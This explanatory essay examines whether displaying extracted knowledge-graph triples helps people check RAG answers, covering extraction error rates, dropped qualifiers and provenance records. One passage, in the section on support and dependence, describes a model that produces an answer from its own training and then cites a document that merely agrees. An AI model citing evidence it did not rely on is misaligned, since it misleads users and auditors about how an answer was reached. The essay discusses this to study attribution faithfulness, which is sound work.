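# Do Explicit Extracted Facts Make AI Answers Easier to Check?

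## The argument for showing extracted facts

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text piece by piece, and much of what they state comes only from patterns in their training data. Researchers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, billions of numbers in which nobody can look up a statement's source. Systems that have to answer from particular documents usually give the model text from those documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software first searches a collection for material related to the question, then gives the model that material along with the question.

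A user who doubts a RAG answer can ask to see the material it was based on. This is normally passages of text, which may be long and only partly relevant. Some designers instead turn the documents into short explicit facts and show those. The standard form is the triple, a fact written as subject, relation and object, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). Turning text, tables or web pages into triples is called extraction, and either a language model or older software can do it.

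Triples that share subjects and objects form a network called a knowledge graph. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets the web's technical standards, maintains RDF, a common format for these graphs. In W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026), one triple records that Bob is interested in the Mona Lisa and another that Leonardo da Vinci created it. Because the painting appears in both, a program can combine them to find people interested in Leonardo's paintings, although neither triple contains that information on its own.

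Users and auditors might both want to look at these facts. A user wants to know whether to believe a particular answer. An auditor is responsible for the whole system and wants to know what it relies on and where it is likely to go wrong.

### From source to reader

Getting from a document to a person's verdict on an answer takes four steps. First, software extracts triples from the document. The system then selects a few of them for the question, and the model writes an answer from those triples, or at least alongside them. Finally, a person looks at both the answer and the triples and decides whether to accept the answer.

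*GraphRAG*, a 2024 Microsoft Research post introducing a system of this kind, gives an example. The researchers used a language model to build a graph of the entities in thousands of Russian and Ukrainian news articles from June 2023. They then asked what Novorossiya, a separatist movement in Ukraine, had done. An ordinary RAG system retrieved no passage that mentioned the name and could not answer. The graph system answered, among other things, that the movement was linked to plans to blow up cash machines of PrivatBank, Ukraine's largest state bank, and printed the number of a graph relationship beside the sentence. That relationship connects the movement to the bank and is linked to a paragraph from a news item of 8 June 2023, with the relevant words highlighted, so a reader can trace the answer to its source in two steps.

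### The case at its strongest

A paragraph of prose mixes several claims. If three sentences are right and half of the fourth is wrong, a checker who must give the whole paragraph one mark can't accurately call it right or wrong. A triple holds one claim. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), the technical specification behind the primer, defines this precisely: a triple denotes a proposition, asserting the triple means claiming that the proposition is true, and a graph amounts to all its asserted triples joined by a logical AND.

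A checker can mark each triple right or wrong, and two checkers can compare their marks. The extraction's precision is the share of extracted triples that are right, and its recall is the share of the source's facts that made it into triples. To do the same for prose, someone first has to split it into single claims, which is more or less extraction.

Software can also search and count triples. Hogan, Vrandečić and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, Knowledge Graphs and Search Engines*, asked three language models which winners of the Turing Award, computer science's main prize, were born in Latin America. The only correct answer is Manuel Blum, born in Venezuela. One model added a man who never won the award, another added Silvio Micali, and the third found no one. A query over a graph of awards and birthplaces would return every match in the graph, and could also count and group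 them. *Knowledge Graph-extended Retrieval Augmented Generation for Question Answering* (2025) similarly argues that gathering all the entities related to a given one is much harder with plain text.

The Turing Award case suggests why people, and not only software, might benefit from seeing extracted facts. The model that wrongly listed Micali also printed "Country of Birth: Italy" under his name, so a reader can see that the answer is wrong without opening a source.

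Showing extracted facts can also make errors easier to correct. In *Think-on-Graph*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) built a system in which a language model moves step by step through a knowledge graph. They asked it for the spring training stadium of the baseball team whose mascot is the Phillie Phanatic, and it wrongly answered Bright House Field. The path behind the answer ran from the mascot to the Philadelphia Phillies to the stadium, and the last triple was out of date. Someone who sees the path can find that triple and fix it. But when a mistake is in a model's parameters, Hogan and colleagues write, even retraining the model on corrected text may not remove it.

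Belova, Xiao and colleagues (2025) make the broadest version of the argument in *GraphMERT*, which describes a system for extracting graphs from specialist text. They argue that experts can inspect, edit and audit an extracted graph, trace each triple to its source text, and in principle erase a fact when the law or a user requires it. All of this is difficult when the knowledge exists only in a model's parameters.

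Most of these advantages, though, are over a model answering from memory. A system that quotes its source passages already avoids much of the criticism. In their comparison, Hogan and colleagues credit ordinary search engines, too, with provenance, the record of which document and passage a piece of information came from. Compared with a quoted passage, a triple still has the advantages of being short, holding one claim, and being easy to search and count. However, Hogan and colleagues also list a lack of nuance among the weaknesses of graphs.

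Counting can also go wrong, as in the Novorossiya answer. One sentence lists Rosen and the Odessa Canning Factory among the movement's targets, and the next lists Roshen and the Odessa Conservatory Factory, with different relationship numbers. These look very much like the same two targets translated differently, but a program counting targets in the graph would count each of them twice.

Researchers who build extraction systems tend to mention the benefit to readers in passing. *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a Meta study of triples taken from web pages, lists "user-facing presentation for improved interpretability" as one value of extraction. The study measured the quality of the triples and the accuracy of the answers, but it did not test the triples with readers, so it offers no evidence for that benefit. Microsoft Research wrote that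 users could "quickly and accurately audit" the output of its system, but it used a language model to grade the system and did not time anyone doing an audit.

### A drug, a triple and a 30-year-old

Showing extracted facts can mislead users. Suppose investigators write in a trial report that a drug cut relapses by 20% in adults over 60. Extraction software turns the sentence into (drug, reduces, relapse). A user asks whether the drug would reduce relapses in a 30-year-old. The system answers yes and shows the triple, which leaves out the age group.

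The triple appears to support the answer, because if the drug reduces relapse in patients of any age, it does so at 30. But the investigators studied people over 60, so their result doesn't show what happens in younger patients. The answer might still be true, but a user who looks only at the triple will wrongly think the report contains evidence for it.

What went missing is a qualifier, meaning a condition on a fact such as its date, its population, its degree of certainty or the person who stated it. (The size of the effect went missing too, which would matter for a different question.)

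Checking the answer against the triples is therefore a separate task from checking the triples against the source. In the drug case, the answer matches the triple, so the user could find the problem only by comparing the triple with the report. Even then, the user might miss it. The report describes a drug that reduced relapse in some people, so a checker might reasonably say that it supports (drug, reduces, relapse), because the triple doesn't specify whether it means some people or everyone.

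RDF can carry qualifiers, but according to the W3C specification it can express relations among more than two things only indirectly. In the primer, it takes four triples to record that Bob has been interested in the Mona Lisa since 4 October 1998. For the drug, an extractor could treat the finding as an entity and attach to it the drug, the outcome, the age group and the size of the effect. This would record the condition, but no single triple would be a complete claim any longer. The reader would have to put the triples back together, which loses some of the brevity that made them attractive.

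Adding a note about age to the original triple doesn't remove the unrestricted claim if (drug, reduces, relapse) remains in the graph as an asserted triple. RDF also lets a graph refer to a triple without asserting it. The specification's example is a graph that records Bob's claim that Alice's family name is Liddell, without asserting that the claim is true. Any display of such a triple has to show that it is not asserted.

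### Four conditions

For the display of triples to help someone check an answer, four things have to hold:

1. The triples are accurate and complete enough for the question.
2. A person can trace each triple to its source.
3. The answer depends on the triples on display.
4. People judge answers better with the triples than without them.

Extracted triples can be wrong. On diabetes papers, Belova and colleagues scored a general-purpose model's triples at 40.2% for factuality and their own system's at 69.8%. A missing triple is harder for a reader to notice than a wrong one, because nothing on the screen shows that it is missing. If the invented trial report also recorded no benefit in a small group of patients under 40, and the software skipped that sentence, the displayed triple would look the same.

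Tracing lets the reader go from a triple back to the source text, where the claim's conditions are intact, but some collections have no source text. *GPTKB Studio* (2026) describes a tool that extracts triples from a language model's own knowledge and lets people browse and audit them. The tool is for inspecting a model's beliefs, including false ones, and its makers warn that triple correctness "is not guaranteed". Auditing such a collection can reveal a lot about the model, but checking whether a triple is true requires evidence from elsewhere.

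### Support and dependence

Readers most easily overlook the condition that the answer must depend on the triples. An answer depends on a piece of evidence if changing the evidence would change the answer, whereas evidence supports a claim if the claim follows from it.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between a correct citation and a faithful one with a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document containing this fact. A reader cannot tell from the answer and citation whether the model used the document or post-rationalized, meaning that it produced Berlin from parametric knowledge and then attached a document that happened to agree.

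Papers often use "faithfulness" to mean dependence, but they don't use the word consistently. Wallat and colleagues point out that earlier work on cited answers used it to mean only that the document supports the statement. They call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and it had a causal effect on the statement.

Support is a matter of content. As *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) points out, supporting evidence would serve just as well if a different model had produced the same answer. Dependence is a fact about one particular system, and no amount of staring at the triple will establish it. Someone has to intervene. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this by removal, mostly with sentences: they delete part of the material the model received and see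 how far the probability of its original answer falls. For a single triple *t* in the material *C*, with question *Q* and answer *R*, the same measure would be

log p(*R* | *C*, *Q*) − log p(*R* | *C* without *t*, *Q*).

A large value means the answer depended on the triple, while a value near zero means the triple made little difference when everything else was left in place.

In the drug example, the test is to delete (drug, reduces, relapse) and ask again. If the system still answers yes, the answer did not depend on the displayed triple and may have come from what the model learned about the drug in training. If the system no longer answers yes, the answer did depend on the triple, and the lost age condition probably caused the error.

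A statement can also depend on a fact that doesn't support it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a model that misinterprets a fact in its material and writes something false. A search for supporting evidence would find nothing, but a removal test would lead the checker to the fact the model misinterpreted.

How much this matters depends on who is checking. A user who only wants to know Germany's capital can rely on a reputable document that supports the answer, however the model reached it. An auditor needs to know how the model reached it, because correcting the stale stadium triple will change only the answers that depend on that triple. Some answers in the Think-on-Graph system don't depend on triples at all, because the model answers entirely from its own knowledge when the search reaches its depth limit without finding enough facts. In another case that Sun and colleagues present, about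 Australia's majority party, the system combined a triple naming Anthony Albanese as prime minister with the model's own knowledge of his party. An auditor can inspect the triple about his office, but there is no triple to inspect for his party.

### Better judgment

The last condition is that people judge answers better, accepting more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones. Explanations can backfire by causing overreliance, which means accepting wrong AI answers that a person could have caught by checking the available evidence. In the drug example, a user could have learned from the trial report that the "yes" was unsupported, but the triple makes opening the report feel unnecessary. A user with no evidence at all might have been more careful.

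Researchers in explainable AI, the wider field that develops methods for making AI systems understandable, rarely test those methods on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched 18,254 papers and found 128, or 0.7%, that reported such tests. They looked for particular terms in titles and abstracts, so they will have missed some, but they note that even a tenfold undercount would raise the figure only to 7%. They also describe papers that treat an explanation as obviously clear because it is concise. They object that even brief texts in a reader's own language can be confusing. This objection applies directly to triples, which are appealing in large part because they are brief.

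Some evidence suggests that professionals want this kind of display. *A Preliminary Roadmap for LLMs as Assistants* (2024) reports surveys and interviews with 20 people who work with knowledge graphs and language models. They preferred results verified from the graph and shown as a visual with a short written summary. This preference doesn't establish whether they would catch more errors with such a display, or whether they would trust a tidy graph more than its contents deserve.

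## Turning source content into triples

The accuracy and completeness of the displayed triples depend on the extraction software and at least as much on the source text. In published results, extracted triples range from nearly perfect on short encyclopedia passages to mostly wrong on ordinary web pages.

### From a page to a graph

Traditional extraction software uses a chain of separate programs to find the names in a text, identify the relations between them, work out which names belong to the same thing, and fit the results to a fixed vocabulary. As *LEC-KG* (2026) points out, a mistake early in the chain carries over into the later steps. A language model can do all these jobs together, according to *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents* (2026), a survey of the field. But *LEC-KG* mentions that language models can invent triples and tend to favor common relations over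 rare but important ones.

The software first splits the document into chunks. In *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports*, Wesslund, Stenström and colleagues (2026) worked with annual reports from Volvo and Elekta. In early tests, models that received whole pages left out important facts, so the researchers settled on chunks of five sentences. But with chunks this small, the model can't see a condition stated six sentences earlier.

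Within each chunk, the software looks for entities (the people, companies, amounts and other things that a triple can be about). It must also work out what expressions such as "he", "it" or "the Group" refer to and substitute the proper name, because a triple like (he, born in, Warsaw) would be useless outside its passage.

Replacing pronouns makes triples easier to understand but harder to find by searching the source for their exact words. Wesslund and colleagues searched the chunks of the Volvo report for the exact subjects of the triples that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from them, and 65.2% of the subjects weren't there. They then had a language model judge whether the chunk mentioned the same thing in other words, and by that measure only 1.6% were missing. They reviewed ten of the model's judgments by hand, and all ten were right.

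Some extractors let the model word relations freely, while others make it choose from a list, which is part of what the field calls an ontology. A list makes triples easier to search and count, because the same relation always has the same name, but facts whose relations aren't on the list can't be recorded. In one sample sentence from the financial study, a cash figure was "largely driven by investing activities". If the list contains only relations for reporting a metric and giving its value, a triple with the relation "driven by" counts as an error, even though those words are in the text.

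The researchers wrote a list of relations by hand from the Volvo report. When Llama 4 Maverick was given this list, it used relations that were not on it in 7.3% of its triples for Volvo and 10.6% for Elekta. When a model wrote a new list for each report, every relation used was on the list. This does not show that the triples were correct, since a relation can be on the list and still be wrong for the sentence.

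Finally, the software merges different names for the same thing. *A2RAG* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a foreign exchange firm that appears in one company's logs and reports as both "CFH" and "CFH Clearing". Unless the software merges the two names, the firm's facts end up in separate parts of the graph, much like those for Rosen and Roshen in the Novorossiya answer.

Merging entities too readily also causes errors. In *Beyond Chunks and Graphs*, Gong, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe a question-answering system built around triples and a case in which one James Tuchet succeeded another. Software that merges entities by name alone would treat the two men as one and record him as his own predecessor. Their system does not merge entities. It keeps the triples in a flat list, and a language model connects them when a question comes in.

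### Scoring an extraction

To score an extractor, researchers need a list of every triple it should have found. Usually, annotators read the source and write this list by hand. Three figures then describe the result:

- precision = right extracted triples ÷ all extracted triples
- recall = right extracted triples ÷ all triples on the annotators' list
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

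F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it stays close to whichever is lower. An extractor that produces one correct triple from a page with 100 facts has a precision of 100% and a recall of 1%, so its F1 is about 2%. F1 is useful for ranking systems, but a person checking answers can't tell from it whether to worry more about wrong triples or missing ones.

Evaluators also have to decide when two differently worded triples mean the same thing. In the Meta study, Sun and colleagues used a program to pair extracted triples with annotated ones by spelling, then used Llama 3.1 70B to judge whether the triples in each pair had the same meaning. Its judgments matched human ones for 95% of 150 sampled pairs. On one test, GPT-4o's F1 was 76.6% by this method, but only 42.1% when the wording had to match exactly.

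### The Meta study of web pages

The Meta study, from September 2025, covers pages that present facts in tables, lists of attributes and values, or looser layouts with a subject at the top and its details below. Annotators wrote out every triple on every page. One set had 180 pages from 60 websites, taken from an older benchmark whose makers had removed ads and menus and truncated large items. These pages held 4,741 triples, or 26.3 per page. The other set had 251 whole pages from 139 websites, much as a RAG system would fetch them, and held 30,263 triples, or 120.6 per page.

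On the cleaned pages, GPT-4o reached an F1 of 94.7% when the prompt included two pages from the same site along with their correct triples. When the example pages came from other sites, the best F1 was about 77%, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o just behind. The best F1 on unfamiliar sites also varied with layout, from 90% for attribute lists to 81% for tables and 63% for the looser layouts. A company that extracts facts from the same few websites every day could therefore get good triples by annotating a couple of pages per site, but a system that has to answer from any page on the web can't annotate every site in advance.

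Sun and colleagues also had a language model write a small extraction program for each website. On cleaned pages from unfamiliar sites, these programs reached an F1 of 61% and ran about 3,000 times faster than even a small language model. The researchers could not get the programs to work on whole pages.

Everything they tried did poorly on whole pages. On unfamiliar sites, GPT-4o had the best F1, 28%, with a precision of 35.1% and a recall of 23.8%. Length was part of the problem. The average page had 110,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and 29% of the pages exceeded the models' limit of about 128,000. So the researchers ran the pages through an automatic cleaning program, which cut the average to 6,000 tokens but also deleted a lot of useful content. Llama 3.1 70B answered 75.9% of questions correctly from the full text of the pages but only 51.8% from the cleaned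 text. GPT-4o therefore missed some triples because the program had already deleted the content they came from.

For an average whole page, the arithmetic looks like this:

- right triples: 120.6 × 0.238 ≈ 29
- extracted triples: 28.7 ÷ 0.351 ≈ 82
- wrong triples: 82 − 29 = 53
- missing triples: 120.6 − 28.7 ≈ 92

This is only an illustration, because the average of 120.6 covers all 251 pages, while the scores come from the 83 pages on unfamiliar sites. "Wrong" means only that a triple had no match on the annotators' list. Each annotated triple can match just one extracted triple, so a harmless duplicate counts as wrong. The models are also old: GPT-4o came out in 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. A newer model that accepts longer inputs could do without the cleaning program, and might do much better for that reason alone. But at the rates in the study, a person looking at the extracted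 triples would see nearly two wrong ones for every right one, and would not see the 92 that were missing.

### Whether triples improve the answers

Errors in the triples matter less if the triples still improve answers. Sun and colleagues tested whether they do by adding triples to the page that the answering model received. With the annotators' correct triples, Llama 3.1 70B improved from 76% to 84% on whole pages from unfamiliar sites, and GPT-4o improved from 86.3% to 90.5%.

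These gains are an upper limit, and probably a generous one. The language model that wrote the questions was given the page's correct triples, so the triples were likely to contain the answers. The researchers then dropped every question that all seven models in a test group could answer, to get questions that would separate the models. That left more room for improvement than an ordinary mix of questions would.

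In practice, a system has to use triples that software extracted, and these barely improved large models' accuracy, if at all. The table shows the accuracy of the study's two largest open models on unfamiliar websites. On whole pages, Sun and colleagues tested software-extracted triples only with answering models that they had first given extra training, either on questions alone or on both questions and extraction.

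| Answering model | Pages | Page only | Page and machine-extracted triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | cleaned | 94.7% | 92.9% |
| Qwen 72B | cleaned | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Llama 70B, trained on questions | whole | 83.2% | 82.3% |
| Qwen 72B, trained on questions | whole | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| Llama 70B, trained on questions and extraction | whole | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Qwen 72B, trained on questions and extraction | whole | 82.0% | 82.3% |

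The whole-page test had at most 1,006 questions, so differences of a point or less could easily be due to chance. Accuracy fell by up to two points on cleaned pages, and the researchers suspect that wrong triples distracted the models. Small models gained more. For example, Llama 3B improved from 72.6% to 77.7% on cleaned pages when it received triples from the automatically written programs.

Teaching Llama 70B to extract triples added almost nothing to its accuracy on whole pages, which was 83.5%, compared with 83.2% after training on questions alone. The study also reports that this was about as accurate as giving the model the correct triples (83.8%). Learning to extract did help the 3B model, which reached 72.6% instead of 66.5%. But improving a model through training doesn't give users any triples to look at.

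The model still had the page in these experiments, and accuracy drops sharply without the source text. In *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini build graphs from collections of text and Llama 3.1 8B answer questions from them. On Natural Questions, a set of mostly simple factual questions, the answers' F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answers, was 34.3% with triples alone, 50.3% with triples and the text they came from, and 64.8% with ordinary RAG over passages. On HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two documents, the corresponding scores were 25.0%, 42.6% and 60.0%.

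The graphs' incomplete coverage explains at least part of this. Han and colleagues found only 65.5% of the correct answer entities in the graph for Natural Questions and 65.8% in the one for HotpotQA. No triple can support an answer that isn't in the graph. Even when the answer entity is present, the triple that connects it to the question may be wrong or missing.

Triples alone did do slightly better on one kind of question, those that the documents can't answer. In a third test set that includes such questions, the system with only triples correctly declined 98.7% of them, compared with 96.0% for ordinary RAG. It may have declined more often just because it had less information. On the answerable questions in that set, it did much worse than ordinary RAG.

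### Easier texts and newer models

Ordinary web pages may be close to the worst case for extracting triples. Gong and colleagues hand-checked the triples extracted from 50 documents in 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and report 95.9% precision and 98.2% recall. These documents are short, averaging 11.6 triples each.

That recall figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of their analysis, which found missing facts in 26 of the 50 documents. The documents produced about 580 triples, of which about 556 were right, so even one missing fact in each of those 26 documents would lower recall to 95.5%. Still, these results are far above the 23.8% on whole web pages. The factuality scores for diabetes papers in the GraphMERT study fell in between. Precision on one kind of document therefore doesn't reliably predict precision on another.

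Several papers from 2026 test newer or different models, with mixed results. *LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text* (2026) tests eight open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using a simple prompt that lists the types of entities and relations to find. The best model, Mistral Small 3.2, had an F1 of 58% when partial matches counted and 49% when they didn't.

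*KGCQual* (2026) compares language models with older extraction tools using an error score (lower is better). On one dataset, the older tool ClausIE scored 0.22, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.30 and Claude 3.7 at 0.33. On another dataset, a small GPT-4 model narrowly beat ClausIE, 0.24 to 0.25. Wesslund and colleagues used models from 2025 on the annual reports, but they couldn't measure precision or recall because they had no annotated triples to compare with.

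All of these models are either small or at least a year old. The strongest models of late 2026 would very likely extract more facts and make fewer mistakes, but these results can't show by how much. Even a better model can't record a condition in a format that has no place for one.

### The kinds of error

Four kinds of error matter to someone checking an answer: inaccurate triples, invented triples, missing triples, and triples that leave out a qualifier.

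An inaccurate triple contradicts or distorts its source. *LinearRAG* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the sentence "Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity", which an extractor might turn into (Einstein, won Nobel Prize for, theory of relativity). The triple looks normal and matches a common belief. The check on the annual reports would have passed it, because that check only tests whether the names occur in the text, but a reader who opened the source would see the problem at once.

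An invented triple has no basis in the source. The extractor in the Wikipedia check produced (Cate Blanchett, is an actress from, Australian) from a sentence that calls someone the husband of the actress Cate Blanchett. The sentence doesn't mention her nationality, which the model may have added from what it learned in training. Because she is Australian, a checker who relied on general knowledge would probably accept the triple. Gong and colleagues found an invented triple in only one of their 50 documents.

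Missing triples were far more common. For example, one sentence describes William I, Elector of Hesse, as the eldest surviving son of Frederick II, but the extractor produced no triple for their relationship. Gong and colleagues list the missing triple as (William I, son of, Frederick II).

But even that model answer leaves out "eldest surviving". If the extractor had produced it, it would have counted as fully correct, although a user would need those two words to see why William inherited and not a brother. The researchers' list of error types doesn't include dropped qualifiers, so their precision of 95.9% doesn't account for this kind of loss.

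The scoring in the Meta study has a similar gap. On one annotated page, for a product called X3216, the label "Base" appears twice with different meanings and values (1.6 and 0.8). The annotators could add a note to tell the two apart, but the scoring ignores these notes. An extractor that returned (X3216, Base, 1.6) and (X3216, Base, 0.8) would get full marks, even though a reader couldn't tell which meaning went with which value.

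Sometimes the extractor drops a qualifier because a triple has no natural place for it. Zhuang and colleagues give the example "Rachel reluctantly agreed to go running with Phoebe". The obvious triple, (Rachel, agreed to run with, Phoebe), is true but makes Rachel sound happy to go. An extractor could use "reluctantly agreed to run with" as the relation, but then a search for everyone who agreed to something might miss her. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that systems should stop extracting relations and instead link entities to the sentences and passages that mention them. That may well be a good way to find text, but it would leave no triples to show readers.

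Leaving out reluctance rarely matters much, but leaving out a condition in a rule or contract does. Liu and colleagues call this problem extraction loss. In their hypothetical example, a document permits Bank A to make high-leverage trades in Region X as long as daily volatility stays below 2.0%, but an extractor may keep only (Bank A, permitted in, Region X). They blame the way developers build extractors, which rewards clean triples, so the software tends to drop whatever doesn't fit. They report seeing this repeatedly in real business documents but don't give a rate.

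Even specialists can easily overlook the loss. In their paper on annual reports, Wesslund and colleagues illustrate triples with the text "EBIT margin was 3.4 (4.9)%", from which one can extract (EBIT_margin, has_value, 3.4%). The triple omits the company, the year and the second number, which is presumably the previous year's figure, as is usual in such reports. This may be harmless within a single report, but in a graph of many companies' reports, a user couldn't tell whose margin it was.

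Splitting a fact can lose information, just as dropping a qualifier can. The extractor in the Wikipedia check turned Denis Sanders's award for the film *A Time Out of War* into two triples, (Denis Sanders, won for, A Time Out of War) and (Denis Sanders, won, Best Short Subject). Both are true, but neither connects the prize to the film. If Sanders had won two prizes for two films, such triples would not show which prize was for which film. The opposite error, packing several facts into one triple, affected 20 of the 50 documents. Triples are useful to a checker mainly because each holds one claim, and this error removes that advantage.

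### The evidence that little is lost

Some researchers have found that turning documents into triples loses very little. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Chain-of-Thought into Generative Retrieval*, built a search system that uses triples as the addresses of documents, so they needed to know whether triples preserve enough to find the right one. They had Llama 3.1 8B summarize each document as triples, and ran the same standard search model over the original documents and over the triples. The scores are the share of relevant documents that the search found, for four sets of questions that require combining several facts:

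| Question set | Original documents | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 60.5% | 57.4% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 58.4% | 56.7% |
| MuSiQue | 33.4% | 35.6% |
| MoreHopQA | 47.6% | 48.6% |

Zhang and colleagues call the loss negligible, which seems fair for search. They suggest triples even helped on two of the sets because triples contain less irrelevant material. Gong and colleagues also found triples useful for search. When their system searched passages instead of triples, the F1 of its answers on 2WikiMultihopQA fell from 66.1% to 23.0%, mainly because it often failed to find the next fact it needed and gave up early.

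But a search only has to find the right document, and a few names and a rough relation are often enough for that. The triple (drug, reduces, relapse) would lead to the trial report about as well as the full sentence would, even without the age group. In Zhang and colleagues' question-answering test, the model answered from the documents themselves, so it had access to any qualifiers the triples had lost, whereas a person who sees only the triples does not.

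Gong and colleagues report that their triples cover 99% of 3,000 questions, but this figure includes questions that are only partly covered. The triples fully covered about 72% of the questions from HotpotQA and from 2WikiMultihopQA, and 23% of those from MuSiQue, which are more complex. If each dataset contributed 1,000 questions, as in the paper's main experiments, the triples fully covered about 56% overall. A question that needs three facts can count as partly covered when the triples include only one, and one of the missing facts may be the answer.

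In another test, the system couldn't read the source passages while it worked through a question. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 56.0% to 41.1% on PopQA, a set of simple questions, from 33.0% to 21.6% on MuSiQue, and from 66.0% to 62.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA. So the passages contained something that the triples lacked, even for simple questions.

Even if triples fully covered every question in a benchmark, that wouldn't show that extraction preserves qualifiers, because the questions are rarely about them. Gong and colleagues test only questions whose answer is a single entity, such as a person or place, or a yes or no. One example is "Who is the child of the performer of the song Me And Bobby McGee?" The system needs two triples, one that names Roger Miller as the performer and one that names Dean Miller as his child, and it counts as successful when it answers "Dean Miller".

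However, many people know the song from Janis Joplin. Roger Miller's earlier recording is only one of several versions. A triple that lists him as the performer omits the others, so a user who had Joplin's version in mind would get a wrong answer that two triples appear to support. The benchmark can't detect this problem because its answer key also lists Miller as the performer.

The results on temporal questions in the study by Han and colleagues don't show whether the triples lost dates, a common qualifier, more than other information. The system with triples alone answered 18.7% of the temporal questions in one set correctly, compared with 30.7% for ordinary RAG. But it did worse by almost exactly the same proportion on questions that require drawing an inference, with 55.8% correct against 92.2%, because the triples were missing a lot of information in general.

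A test of qualifiers should use pairs of questions that differ only in the condition. For the imagined rule about Bank A, the two questions could be whether the bank may make high-leverage trades in Region X on a day when volatility is 1%, and whether it may do so on a day when volatility is 3%. The document permits the trades only in the first case, but a system that has only the triple (Bank A, permitted in, Region X) has no basis for answering the two questions differently.

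## Tracing facts to their sources and auditing the whole collection

If the software had kept a link from (Bank A, permitted in, Region X) to the sentence it came from, a reader could follow the link and find the volatility limit. A provenance record stores links like this. The link has to point to the exact passage, because few readers will search a 40-page report for one condition.

### What the record should hold

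The record must include at least the document and its version, the exact passage, the model or program that extracted the triple, and the date of extraction. Publishers correct documents, so a passage can change or move between versions. An auditor who finds that one model misreads tables will want to retrieve everything else that model extracted.

On its own, the triple from the invented trial report is just (drug, reduces, relapse). With its qualifiers and a full record, it might look like this:

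| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Triple | (drug, reduces, relapse) |
| Population | adults over 60 |
| Size of effect | 20% fewer relapses |
| Source sentence | "The drug cut relapses by 20% in adults over 60." |
| Document | trial report, version 2 |
| Position | characters 18,204 to 18,250 |
| Extractor | Model X, 3 March 2026 |
| Human review | none yet |

A user who asks about a 30-year-old can now see that the evidence is about people over 60. A program can filter triples by the population field, but software extracted that field too and may have got it wrong, so the reader needs the source sentence to check it. One sentence isn't enough if the investigators gave the age limit only in their methods section and wrote just "The drug cut relapses by 20%" in their results. The record would then have to point to both places.

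Extraction software doesn't always copy its evidence exactly. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of 2,289 research reports, checked a random sample of its extracted quotations. Of these, 50.8% matched the source word for word, 22.0% differed slightly in spacing or punctuation, and 25.6% were paraphrases. A reader can't find a paraphrase by searching the source for its exact words, and a paraphrase can lose a qualifier just as a triple can.

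*TASCopilot* (Jacobson, Purohit and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for scientists who study materials with a neutron instrument in Maryland. It extracts facts from papers and marks those it classifies as supported. Two of the researchers reviewed 268 of these facts and found 186 correct with a sound citation. Another 27 had the right value but a defective citation. For example, the model cited the wrong part of the paper or joined separate fragments into one quotation. A reader who followed such a citation might reject a correct fact.

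The system now looks for each quoted passage in the paper and stores the paper's own text, with its character positions, instead of the model's version. If it can't find the passage, it flags the quotation for review. As Jacobson and colleagues point out, a match proves only that the text is in the paper. A person still has to judge whether it supports the fact.

### Where to keep it

RDF, the standard format for graphs, can record provenance using named graphs. A named graph is a set of triples with its own identifier, which other triples can use as their subject. A developer could put (drug, reduces, relapse) in a graph named G1, then write (G1, extracted from, trial report) and (G1, extracted on, 3 March 2026).

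Nanopublications work this way. Each is a small package of data in which one named graph holds the claim, another its provenance, and a third the details of the publication itself. One nanopublication from NeverBlink (2026), an assessment of a research paper, identifies the software agent that created it and gives the time of creation to the millisecond. The time when the claim was true is a qualifier and needs a separate field.

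Developers can also add fields directly to the triple. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?*, built graphs from 17 papers on children's mental well-being and gave each triple a source field that identifies the paper and the section, such as the discussion. But the software also creates triples by splitting compound entities or adding broader concepts, and for these the field contains only "split" or "abstract". To trace one of these to a document, a reader first has to find the triple it came from.

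The extra field can also be misleading if a model writes it. *Data Overdose?* (Elliott, Levitt and colleagues, 2025) adds a context field to each triple, making it a "quadruple". Its example is the sentence "Subtle biomarkers that researchers had previously ignored have been identified." The extracted triple is (subtle biomarkers, have been identified by, researchers), and the context field repeats the claim that researchers discovered them. But the sentence doesn't specify who identified the biomarkers, and it mentions researchers only as the people who had ignored them. A checker comparing the triple with the context field would find that they agree, because the model made the same mistake in both.

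Elliott and colleagues keep the intermediate sentences from each extraction step, so an auditor can find the step where a mistake like this occurred.

A triple may also have several sources. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) describes a climate science graph that stores, for each triple, the identifier of every paper that stated it and the passage from each. Of the triples taken from the papers, 11.0% have two or more source papers. The graph doesn't distinguish the paper that made a finding from later papers that repeat it, so an auditor could mistake one result and two restatements for three independent results.

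Some graphs also need to record human decisions. *Beyond source attribution* (2026) deals with a graph of scholarship in a field where researchers disagree about categories. It recommends storing the source's own category separately from the label used for searching and from the curator's decision to include a passage in a comparison. Otherwise, a curator's new label could look like new evidence.

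Facts can also be traced to sources other than prose. *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (2026) describes a system for technical standards that links parts of its graph to diagrams and equations.

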